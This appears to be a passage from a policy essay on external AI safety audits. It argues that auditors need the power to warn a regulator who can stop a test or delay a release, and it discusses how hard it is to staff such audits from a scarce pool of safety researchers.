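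Auditors would need the power to act on what they found, at a minimum by sending an urgent warning to a regulator that can order a company to stop a test or delay a release. Without that power, OpenAI's on-call staff could have told an auditor in June that the test could continue, as they told their colleagues. Regular audits would also expose more of the careless companies, which gives companies more reason to take precautions in the race model described earlier.

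Finding the auditors may be the hardest problem. They would need the same skills as safety researchers, who are scarce and whom developers and grant-makers already compete to hire. Hiring 130 auditors for one company could take experienced people away from research. A government could start with a smaller levy and audit only the most capable models, then expand as more people learned to do the work.
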